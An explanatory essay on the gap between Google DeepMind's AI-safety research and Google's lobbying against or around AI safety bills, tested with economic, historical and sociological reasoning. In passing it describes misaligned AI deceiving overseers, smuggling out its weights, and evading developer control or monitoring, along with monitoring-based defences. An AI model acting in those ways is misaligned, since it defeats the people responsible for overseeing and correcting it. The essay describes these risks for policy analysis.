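# Why Google DeepMind's Risk Research and Google's Lobbying Diverge: Three Explanations and How to Test Them

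## What DeepMind says about AI risk and what Google asks of lawmakers

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, which belongs to the holding company Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023. Hassabis runs the merged laboratory, which builds the Gemini models behind Google's AI products. It competes with OpenAI and Anthropic over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It also employs researchers who study how such models could do grave damage, and publishes their findings.

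Google, meanwhile, has opposed or tried to soften some of the laws aimed at that damage. "The gap" below means the difference between the dangers DeepMind's research describes and the rules Google supports or opposes. There are three competing explanations for it. The commercial explanation is that Google opposes rules because they cost it money or slow it down, especially relative to rivals. The research explanation is that Google sincerely thinks research must solve misalignment (roughly, AI systems knowingly causing harm their developers did not intend) before anyone can usefully regulate it. The international explanation is that Google accepts binding rules, meaning requirements that a public authority can enforce with penalties or by refusing market access, but wants international bodies to make them instead of single states or countries. How much these explanations need to account for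 depends on the size of the gap, which takes some care to establish because trade groups to which Google belongs do much of the lobbying attributed to Google.

Given how the company runs, it is hard to believe that the laboratory and its parent do not talk to each other. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of new models, and a council of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board that advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The same document credits "our researchers" with DeepMind's safety work and mentions the prospect of AI systems "becoming misaligned and deceiving human users", so Alphabet's directors have at least had the chance to hear about both.

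### The April 2025 paper

The laboratory's fullest account of these dangers is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose thirty authors include Legg. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to avoid "severe harm", defined as incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly qualifies, but a self-driving car crash does not, since fatal crashes happen regularly anyway. They don't draw a line between those two cases because they think society should draw it, not Google DeepMind. They focus on systems that would match or beat the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030.

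DeepMind sorts the routes to severe harm by who, if anyone, means to do wrong, because stopping a hostile person takes different tools from stopping a hostile AI system. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when a model gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive the scrutiny of its human overseers. DeepMind uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a model with an ingrained bias or one that training has convinced that some harmful action is good, so misalignment is broader than deception.

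A mistake is harm that the system causes without foreseeing it. An AI agent running a power grid, unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, might overload the line and cause an outage. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. A race in which each developer cuts its safety work because the others have would fit that definition. The four areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

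Shah and colleagues address only two of these kinds of risk, misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI system's errors as on human errors, where it has already made severe harm extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often involving new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to supply. These exclusions are sensible for a technical paper, but they mean that DeepMind's main safety document has least to offer on structural risks, where public rules would seem to matter most.

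Under the plan for misuse, the developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer tightens security around the model's weights and restricts who can use the capability. A red team, sometimes working with outside partners, then attacks these safeguards to find weaknesses. DeepMind already does this through its Frontier Safety Framework, a company policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds.

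The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model with AI-assisted supervision, for instance by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the trained model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it closely.

Shah and colleagues discuss governance only briefly, but they call technical work "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important". They give two reasons. If one developer blocks dangerous uses and another does not, an attacker can switch to the less secure system. And if one developer races ahead with no regard for safety, restraint by everyone else may not accomplish much. They therefore call for a wide consensus on shared standards, so that competition between developers does not turn into a "race to the bottom on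 safety".

Consensus is much weaker than law, and it is compatible with Google's policy page *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, which supports "clear industry-driven technical standards" and lists the April 2025 paper under the company's views on AGI. Read strictly, then, the paper and the policy do not contradict each other. But a voluntary standard does not constrain incautious developers, who were the reason for wanting a standard.

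### Google's record on four measures

*Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) is the broadest comparison of AI companies' dealings with lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compiled this table for its index of company safety practices. The table is useful but needs careful reading, partly because the institute itself registered support for one of the California bills. Several links include the tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses it supplies, which suggests that some of the searching was automated. The table also often attributes to "Google DeepMind" what press reports attribute to Google.

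The documents for California are firmer. Before a hearing, staff of the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection write an analysis that explains what a bill would do and lists the organisations that have registered a position on it. Its analyses of the two California bills are *SB 1047* (2024) and, for the successor bill, *SB 53* (2025). The table below describes each bill as those analyses do. They cover SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024, SB 53 as it stood in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act as that state's legislature first passed it. Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

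| Measure | What it required | Google's own position | Trade groups' positions (not Google's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (the governor vetoed it) | For models costing over $100 million to train: a written safety protocol, a shutdown capability, outside audits, and no release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Opposed unless amended | TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it |
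| SB 53, California, 2025 (now law) | For developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million: publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each model, report critical incidents within 15 days; penalties up to $1 million | None registered | Chamber of Progress opposed it; TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless amended |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (now law) | A safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, penalties up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat | None in the institute's comparison | Tech:NYC and CCIA asked the governor for a veto |
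| Federal preemption, 2025 | One national framework in place of state AI laws | Supports it | Tech:NYC and CCIA warned that a state law could conflict with federal policy |

SB 1047 is the only one of the three state bills that Google demonstrably fought in its own name. The company does not appear on the committee's register of 18 June 2024. By 12 August, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) had quoted a letter in which Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The attribution of these words is uncertain, because *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, a Reuters explainer (Bensinger, 2024), attributes very similar words to Meta. Both reports say that Google wrote to lawmakers to object. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google argued that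 testing before deployment and state oversight would burden developers and fragment regulation, and it urged California to align with federal efforts.

"Oppose unless amended" leaves room for a deal, and the bill's author, San Francisco senator Scott Wiener, amended it that August. He dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have overseen the industry, as TechRepublic noted in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. He also removed criminal penalties for perjury. Anthropic, which had suggested some of the changes, concluded that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks. After the amendments, Bensinger still listed Google among the companies with objections.

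California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed the two houses of the Legislature on 28 and 29 August, according to the bill's text, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Before the veto, at least 113 current and former employees of five AI companies, including Google DeepMind, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The count does not separate DeepMind's staff from the rest, so it shows that there was disagreement inside the laboratory but not how much.

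After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener introduced SB 53, which mostly requires transparency. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) calls the resulting law the first of its kind. According to the committee's analysis, legislators made several changes to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

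The official register for SB 53 lists Google as neither a supporter nor an opponent. Google may still have spoken privately with legislators, but the register does not show that it opposed the bill. In its late 2025 update, the Future of Life Institute fills Google's SB 53 entry with the views of TechNet, a trade group that represents Google and others. The Institute describes TechNet as opposing the bill, while the register lists it as opposed unless amended.

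In a joint letter, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce told Wiener that they shared the goal of safe and responsible development. They complained that the bill exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they asked for lighter penalties and at least 60 days to correct violations. These requests may be self-serving, but the groups were negotiating the bill's terms. We can't tell from the letter which of the requests, if any, Google cared about.

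There is less evidence for New York. The institute's entry for Google on the RAISE Act lists only the veto requests from Tech:NYC and CCIA, and notes both groups' ties to Google. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* lists the act as enacted on 19 December 2025. President Trump issued an executive order on preemption the same month, and the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* lists it beside the signing of the New York law.

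On preemption Google speaks for itself again. Its response to the federal government's AI Action Plan in 2025 called for federal leadership and warned, in the institute's summary, that state rules could hinder innovation. That August Bloomberg Government, in *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025), named Google with OpenAI and Meta as companies pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. It is the broadest request in the record, since it applies to state laws that nobody has yet drafted. (In Europe too, by the institute's account, the company had lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" class.)

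Other AI companies have taken similar positions to Google's. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* observes that most of the companies SB 1047 would have covered had major reservations about it. In the institute's comparison, OpenAI and Meta also opposed the bill and supported preemption. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, backed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and spent part of 2025 arguing against preemption, though it said in its endorsement that frontier safety is best handled at the federal level.

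In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI a C and Anthropic a C+, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These overall grades cover safety practice as a whole, so they are of limited help in judging lobbying. Google stands out less for its lobbying than for the research it publishes alongside it.

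### Three versions of the gap

The claim that Google contradicts DeepMind on AI risk can refer to three different charges. The first is silence, where Google's researchers stress a risk and Google leaves it out of what it tells lawmakers. The second is opposition, where Google asks lawmakers to reject or weaken a rule aimed at that risk. The third is about jurisdiction, where Google accepts the rule's aim but disputes who should make it. Each charge requires different evidence, so proving one does not prove the others.

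SB 1047 and SB 53 address dangers close to those DeepMind describes. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a "critical harm" if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The April 2025 paper gives the same example of misuse, without the dollar threshold. SB 1047 also counted serious crimes that a model commits autonomously. SB 53 covers misalignment more fully. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

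The remedies also match. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, put safeguards in place and allow outside checks, and DeepMind's plan for addressing misuse has much the same steps. The committee's staff remarked in 2024 that the bill's risk assessments broadly followed "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar point about SB 53 when it named Google among the companies with voluntary commitments to safety testing. Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, described that bill as requiring a handful of powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already share, "albeit inconsistently", and to follow their own policies. The bills would mainly have added enforcement to DeepMind's existing practice, through a state official who could sue, a penalty and,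 in SB 1047, an auditor.

The charge of silence fits the record least well of the three. Google's policy page links to the April 2025 paper, and its annual report describes misaligned systems deceiving their users. A narrower version of the charge may hold for Google's dealings with lawmakers. The arguments that reporters and the institute attribute to the company there concern innovation, cost and fragmentation, not whether a model might deceive the people overseeing it. The Markup also found that Google wrote little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections in its lengthy letter on the bill, and the company declined to comment on them.

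Judging by Google's own statements, SB 1047 is the only one of the state bills it opposed. If the trade groups' positions are counted as Google's, it would seem to have opposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act too, so it matters whose position is being cited. The rest of Google's lobbying is about jurisdiction. Its support for preemption is an argument that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI, and that argument was already part of the case against SB 1047.

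However, the jurisdiction reading holds only if Washington is going to make a rule. Otherwise, saying that Washington should make it instead of Sacramento amounts to opposing it. When Google urged California to align with federal efforts in 2024, those efforts consisted largely of voluntary commitments and an executive order that, as The Markup noted at the time, the Republican platform promised to repeal. Congress had passed nothing. Google's letter would read the same whether the company sincerely wanted a federal law or had noticed that deferring to the federal government meant no enforceable rule for the time being.

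### The case that there is little to explain

Perhaps none of this needs much explaining, because a person can worry about AI risk and still oppose a badly drafted bill. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) made this argument when they requested a veto of SB 1047. They agreed that regulatory efforts on AI safety are "critical" but said that the bill "missed the mark entirely". People without models to sell also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and other Democrats in California's congressional delegation, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, though Li had once been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Newsom, who had told an audience that the state had "an obligation to lead", vetoed the bill. Even Anthropic, which talks about catastrophic risk as much as any company does, gave the amended text only guarded approval.

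The April 2025 paper lends this defence some support. It warns that premature regulation can often backfire, but makes an exception for severe harms, where waiting for the evidence is not an option. The timing also helps the defence a little, because Google sent its letter most of a year before the paper came out and so could not have been contradicting it. But Hassabis and Legg were already worried by May 2023, when both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

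This defence seems good enough for SB 1047. Informed people who took the danger seriously disagreed about the bill, apparently including people inside DeepMind, and Google's letter is about what one would expect from a company that was sceptical of it. The defence is weaker for the rest of Google's record. SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and mostly required transparency. If Google's only objection to SB 1047 was its drafting, SB 53 fixed the problem, yet Google did not publicly endorse it, as a direct competitor did. This is weak evidence, because companies keep quiet about most bills, including ones they find acceptable.

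Support for preemption is harder to explain by objections to how particular bills are drafted, because preemption would block good state bills too. It needs the separate premise that states are the wrong bodies to make such rules. That premise is reasonable, since fifty different reporting regimes would be a real nuisance and a California statute does not reach a developer in Hangzhou. But by the paper's own reasoning, safeguards work against misuse only if all frontier developers adopt them. If that is right, the remedy is a binding rule with wider reach than California's. Google endorsed none of the three state bills, and the institute summarises the national framework Google asked for in 2025 as chiefly a way to avoid fragmentation. The nearest thing to an exception came in July 2026, when Hassabis called for outside testing of frontier models.

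## How a company's motives can be inferred from what it does

Hassabis's call for outside testing is hard to interpret on its own, because all three explanations predict that Google will sometimes speak up for safety. They also predict that it will warn about harm to innovation and ask for consistent rules. A company that only wanted to protect its revenue would use these arguments because they persuade lawmakers better than complaints about costs. A company that thought research had to come first would warn that premature rules could lock in the wrong methods, and one that wanted international rules would object to a patchwork of state laws. Letters to a legislature from these three companies might therefore be hard to tell apart.

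### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. In one version, a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 1 from the undemanding job and 0 from the demanding one, which would only stress her. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can learn her ability by asking. In another version, the demanding job pays better, and a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from it. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

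Google's position with lawmakers is more like the second version. Lawmakers presumably want to regulate careless companies more tightly than careful ones, and every company wants lawmakers to think it is careful. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT course lecture, gives the general result that a message is uninformative if the sender always wants the same response to it.

In the *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the business group told the governor that government regulation of AI had an "important and appropriate role", then urged him to veto SB 1047 as premature and as a duplicate of federal efforts. The remark about regulation did not commit the Chamber to supporting any particular rule, so a lobby could have written it whether it sincerely wanted a better bill or wanted no bill at all.

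Some of what a company says is still informative. Farrell and Rabin also discuss a version of Sally who wants to exaggerate her ability a little, but not so much that she ends up in a job she can't do. Her rough claims can then be credible, and they can be more precise the closer her interests are to Rayco's. Lobbying letters are somewhat similar. A company that wants a bill changed has to tell legislators what to change, so its specific requests (60 days to correct violations, for example) are more informative than its declarations of principle. Farrell and Rabin also concede that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

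The usual contrast is with costly signals. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to deliver. Its brief on signalling in AI describes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
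- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is an example.

Anthropic sent a costly signal in April 2026 by giving up public sales of the most capable model it had built, Claude Mythos Preview. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, the company published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, even though it did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model was too capable at cybersecurity tasks for broad release. It gave access to selected partners instead, so that defenders could prepare before attackers had anything similar. The signal was mixed,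 because the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was.

An expensive action is evidence of a company's motives only if a company with different motives would have been less willing to take it. In the standard economic account, an able worker proves her ability by getting more education than a less able worker would be willing to get. Google's safety research probably also helps it recruit scientists and reassure customers, so a purely commercial Google might fund much of it anyway. A purely commercial Google would be much less likely to support a binding rule that slowed it down more than its rivals.

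### What a company wants and what it will settle for

Even support for a binding rule can mislead about a company's motives, because companies choose among the options they think they have. If a legislature is going to pass one of two bills that a company dislikes, the company may well campaign for the milder one. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) distinguishes between a "genuine preference" and "reluctant acquiescence" in such cases.

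Their main example is the Social Security Act of 1935, which created compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance in the United States. Some employers supported it, but Hacker and Pierson argue that many did so only because they feared something worse. The Depression had weakened business politically and given the Democrats enormous majorities in Congress. Marion Folsom, a Kodak executive who advised on the legislation, estimated that about five percent of employers favoured anything like it. On this reading, the support of a few businesses was evidence of how much influence business had lost.

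*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) tests the same idea on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. In January 1964 Karl Schlotterbeck of the national Chamber of Commerce told Congress that help with the medical costs of the elderly was "not needed" because more than 90 percent of them already had adequate care. That November the Democrats won a landslide, which made it almost certain that some version of Medicare would pass. In May 1965 Schlotterbeck told Congress that the Chamber agreed some retired people had trouble paying for hospital care, and he recommended cash benefits. The finances of the elderly can't have changed much in those sixteen months, so the Chamber more likely changed its position because it had less chance of blocking a law.

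John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee responsible, made a similar turn. After the election he told his party that "opposition to Medicare is not enough" and proposed a voluntary federal insurance plan covering doctors' visits, which he hoped would be a smaller substitute for the Democrats' bill. The committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, astonished him by adding the plan to that bill, and it became Part B of Medicare. A historian who read only Byrnes's statements from 1965 might think he had sincerely wanted to create the programme.

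Broockman's remedy is to compare what someone says at different times and to different audiences. Mills told older audiences in Arkansas that some form of Medicare was necessary, but he never claimed credit for it in front of the state's chambers of commerce, even after it passed. The forum post *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* similarly accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of making vague statements to please opposing audiences without committing to anything. A speaker's message can also differ between audiences for innocent reasons. Google's researchers write about deceptive models and its lobbyists write about compliance costs partly because those are their subjects.

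Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, disputes this account of Medicare. He argues that many large corporations genuinely supported the programme, and that scholars have been too quick to dismiss their support as camouflage. He objects that nothing worse than Medicare was under consideration in 1965, so fear of a worse alternative cannot explain why business groups changed their position. Broockman could reply that they feared the administration's own bill, and Byrnes's private papers do support Broockman's reading of him. But Swenson also complains that historians infer what businesses thought from the official positions of national associations, and here he seems to be right. Chapin (2019), a historian who largely sides with him, notes that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. This is a good reason not to treat the positions of TechNet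 or CCIA as Google's own.

Strategic behaviour could distort Google's record in either direction. Google might support a rule it dislikes to avoid a harsher one. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a US government moving towards "ad hoc government control" of AI. On 2 June 2026 an executive order called on companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release. After lobbying, that period had reportedly been cut from 90 days. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. So when Hassabis spoke in July, a company could no longer assume that the government would leave it alone if there were no orderly system of testing.

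Broockman points out that a political actor may also oppose a measure it prefers to the status quo, in the hope of winning further concessions. Google's "oppose unless amended" position on SB 1047 could have been such a bargaining stance, in which case the company was less hostile to the bill than its position suggested.

### Weighing an observation

A more disciplined approach is to ask how probable each observation would be if each explanation were true. Write P(E | H) for the probability of observing E if explanation H is correct. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), is how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief: the odds between two explanations after an observation are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With three explanations, the probability of the first after the observation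 is

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + P(E | H₃) × P(H₃)]

To update the probability of each explanation, we multiply its starting probability by the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the updated probabilities add up to one.

In this invented example, someone with no initial view gives each explanation a probability of one third. Google then asks for an amendment that would exempt its own products but not its rivals'. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of such a request is 0.8 under the commercial explanation and 0.4 under each of the others.

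| Explanation | Before | Probability of the observation | Before × probability | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.50 |
| Research | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| International | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.533 | 1 |

The observation is twice as probable under the commercial explanation as under either the research or the international explanation, so the odds favoring the commercial explanation over each of them rise from even to two to one. There is still a one in two chance that the commercial explanation is wrong. The research and international explanations remain equally likely, because the observation is equally probable under both.

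If the observation had a probability of 0.8 under all three explanations, each product would be 0.267, the total would be 0.8, and each explanation would keep its starting probability of one third. The same happens with 0.1 or any other shared value. Statements that require no sacrifice tend to have this effect. Yarhi-Milo, in an article in *International Security* on how states judge one another's intentions, explains the intuition that actors with benign and malign intentions could equally take an action that requires no sacrifice, so the action doesn't reveal their plans. A Google statement that AI safety matters therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one.

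The absence of an expected action is also evidence. If Google had the chance to request the amendment and did not, the probabilities of that under the three explanations would be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the probability of the commercial explanation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.14. Google's absence from the register on SB 53 is similar but much weaker evidence, because the register does not capture private lobbying.

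Repeated requests are also easy to overcount. A second request with the same probabilities would raise the probability of the commercial explanation from 0.50 to 0.67 only if it were independent of the first, given the motive. Ten letters based on the same talking points are closer to one observation than to ten.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for Google, and reasonable people will choose different ones. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes a critic consider the other explanations. Someone who suspects that Google cares mostly about money will notice that the commercial explanation predicts its opposition to SB 1047, but may overlook that a company with sincere doubts about regulating an immature science would probably have opposed the bill too.

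### When several explanations are true

The calculation above assumes that exactly one explanation is correct, which is probably false. A Google executive could believe that SB 1047 would cost the company money, that research on misalignment was not ready to be turned into law, and that an international body should write the rules. These beliefs are compatible, and each is a reason to oppose the bill.

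It makes more sense to ask which motive determines what Google does when its motives conflict. Imagine a treaty that set strict and expensive limits on frontier models. A company that mainly wanted international rules would have reason to accept it, while one that mainly wanted to protect its revenue would look for objections. Google's response would be evidence of which motive was stronger, even if it sincerely held both. On this reading, a probability of 0.50 for the commercial explanation means an even chance that the commercial motive determines what Google does in such conflicts. The answer may also vary with the stakes. Google might accept a cheap reporting requirement for the sake of safety and still fight a rule that delayed its products.

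### When a company disagrees with itself

The analysis so far has treated Google as a single actor with a single set of beliefs, but its employees disagree with one another. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* counted around 120 signatures on the September 2024 letter supporting SB 1047 from current and former staff of DeepMind and its rivals. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Google had complained that testing before deployment was burdensome, which could be true even if the tests were feasible. But the letter makes it harder to argue that people who understood the technology generally thought such testing premature.

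The signatories included Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, as well as researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google Brain. A few months earlier, The Markup reported, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for better protection for whistleblowers. In an open letter quoted in a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047, they wrote that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". These insiders were in effect endorsing the commercial explanation for the industry as a whole. But people who sign such letters are not a random sample of employees, and a researcher may know little about how the company's lobbyists choose their positions.

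In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) use the term decoupling for organisations whose parts behave this differently. They argue that organisations adopt many of their departments and policies because outsiders expect any respectable organisation of that type to have them. Their examples include research and development units, and safety programmes that companies adopt once public opinion and the law demand them. These structures often conflict with the pressures of daily work, and the organisation lets the two run separately instead of resolving the conflict. It delegates activities to professionals, keeps its goals vague and avoids inspecting the results too closely. This reduces internal disputes and wins support from a wider range of outsiders.

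None of this requires anyone to lie. People in a decoupled organisation assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Meyer and Rowan stress that the resulting good faith is "in no way fraudulent".

The gap could arise in the same way. Suppose that DeepMind hires safety researchers because it worries about the risks and because a serious AI laboratory is expected to have them. The researchers publish their findings, and other scientists judge their work. Google's policy staff answer to managers who want to know what a bill would cost and whether it would delay a product. When a bill comes up, the policy staff consult lawyers and product teams. Nobody asks the safety researchers whether the bill would reduce the dangers described in their papers, because doing so is nobody's job. The lobbyists could then oppose a law aimed at risks the researchers consider severe, with each group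 assuming that the other is doing its job well.

This account is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that Google works this way. The company's council on AGI risks counts somewhat against it, since its members are in a position to notice a contradiction between the research and the lobbying. If they noticed one and did nothing, the contradiction would no longer be unintended.

Decoupling also does not explain which pressures the policy staff respond to. They might share the researchers' doubts about regulating too early, or prefer international rules. If they respond mainly to cost and speed, the commercial explanation would be right about Google's lobbying even if no executive had decided to put revenue ahead of safety.

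## Explanation one: commercial interest and the race after ChatGPT

The commercial explanation combines two claims. One is that Google, like any large company, has a standing interest in avoiding cost, liability and disclosure. The other is that Google changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google's search business seemed to have a serious competitor for the first time in years. The two claims imply different dates for when Google began resisting AI rules, so the dates of its lobbying help to distinguish them.

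### Standing interest and rivalry

The standing-interest version assumes that rules on AI cost developers money by adding compliance work, making it easier for people to sue, and forcing companies to disclose things they would rather keep private. It also assumes that Google has more to lose than most, because it puts AI in nearly everything it sells, and that its lobbyists resist a rule whenever they expect it to cost Google more than Google would gain from it. If so, Google should have begun objecting as soon as anyone proposed expensive rules, whether or not a rival was ahead of it. It should also object to expensive rules unrelated to AI safety.

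In the rivalry version of this explanation, Google could be cautious until November 2022 because nobody threatened its main business. ChatGPT then made delay much more damaging to that business, so Google turned against rules on frontier models, which tend to cause delay. If this version is right, the record should show that Google was fairly relaxed about regulation before ChatGPT, and that afterwards it fought rules that slow down releases and dropped restrictions it had placed on itself.

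A race can also give a company a reason to want rules, so rivalry explains opposition to them less well than it seems to. Suppose Google and one rival each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table gives invented payoffs, with Google's first.

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Google tests carefully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Google hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

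Google does better by hurrying whether the rival tests carefully (4 instead of 3) or hurries (2 instead of 1). The rival is in the same position, so both hurry and each gets 2. A rule that made both test carefully would raise each payoff to 3. A company in a race like this should welcome a rule that binds everyone, which is close to Shah and colleagues' argument for shared standards.

The race gives Google a reason to oppose a rule only if we add another assumption. Google might expect the rule to bind it but not its rival, in which case its payoff falls from 2 to 1. Or it might expect to win, so that hurrying is worth more to it than mutual caution. SB 1047 would have covered Google's main American rivals, but California would have struggled to enforce it against a developer in China. So rivalry alone doesn't explain why Google would oppose the bill. Google would also have had to worry about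 China or think it was winning, and in 2024 it was far from obvious that it was.

### Google before ChatGPT

In January 2020 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote in the Financial Times that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation. He cited deepfakes and abuses of facial recognition as examples of the dangers and called for governments to align their rules, according to Global Government Forum's *Google CEO calls for AI regulation* (2020). Journalists were sceptical. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) described the article as reading "like a preemptive strike". A report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) described the latest trend among Silicon Valley executives as embracing regulation, provided the rules were on their terms.

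Pichai's article committed Google to nothing. The specifics came four months later, when the European Commission asked for comments on its plans for AI rules. In a 45-page submission, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020), Google argued that many existing laws were broad enough to apply to AI and that new rules should build on them to fill any gaps. Google's blog post *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* set out its requests more fully. The company agreed that some uses of AI deserved extra scrutiny, but it wanted a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk uses. The Commission had suggested that high-risk systems be assessed before anyone used them. Google preferred to extend existing regulatory reviews and proposed that, for the rare uses those reviews didn't cover, companies assess themselves, following official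 guidance.

These are the requests of a company that accepts regulation in principle but wants to keep compliance costs low. They may well be sincere, since having two agencies review the same medical device is wasteful. But they also closely resemble what Google asked of California four years later, when it faced a rival and complained about the burden of testing before deployment.

Google took similar positions in two submissions that had nothing to do with a race to build frontier models. When the Commission consulted in 2021 on changing its liability rules to cover software and AI, Google argued in its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules* that the existing framework worked and that nobody had yet produced real-world evidence of a problem. Google (2021) also told the Irish government that it favoured a clearer framework for digital platforms but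 worried that the EU's proposed rules seemed to target a handful of companies.

The EU's AI Act is a closer test, because it came to cover those models. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. General-purpose models can be used for almost anything, so it was unclear how the law should treat them. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on a Google model, the law could put most of the duties on Google or on the hospital. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the big technology companies pushed intensely for the burden to fall on "downstream deployers", such as the hospital in this example.

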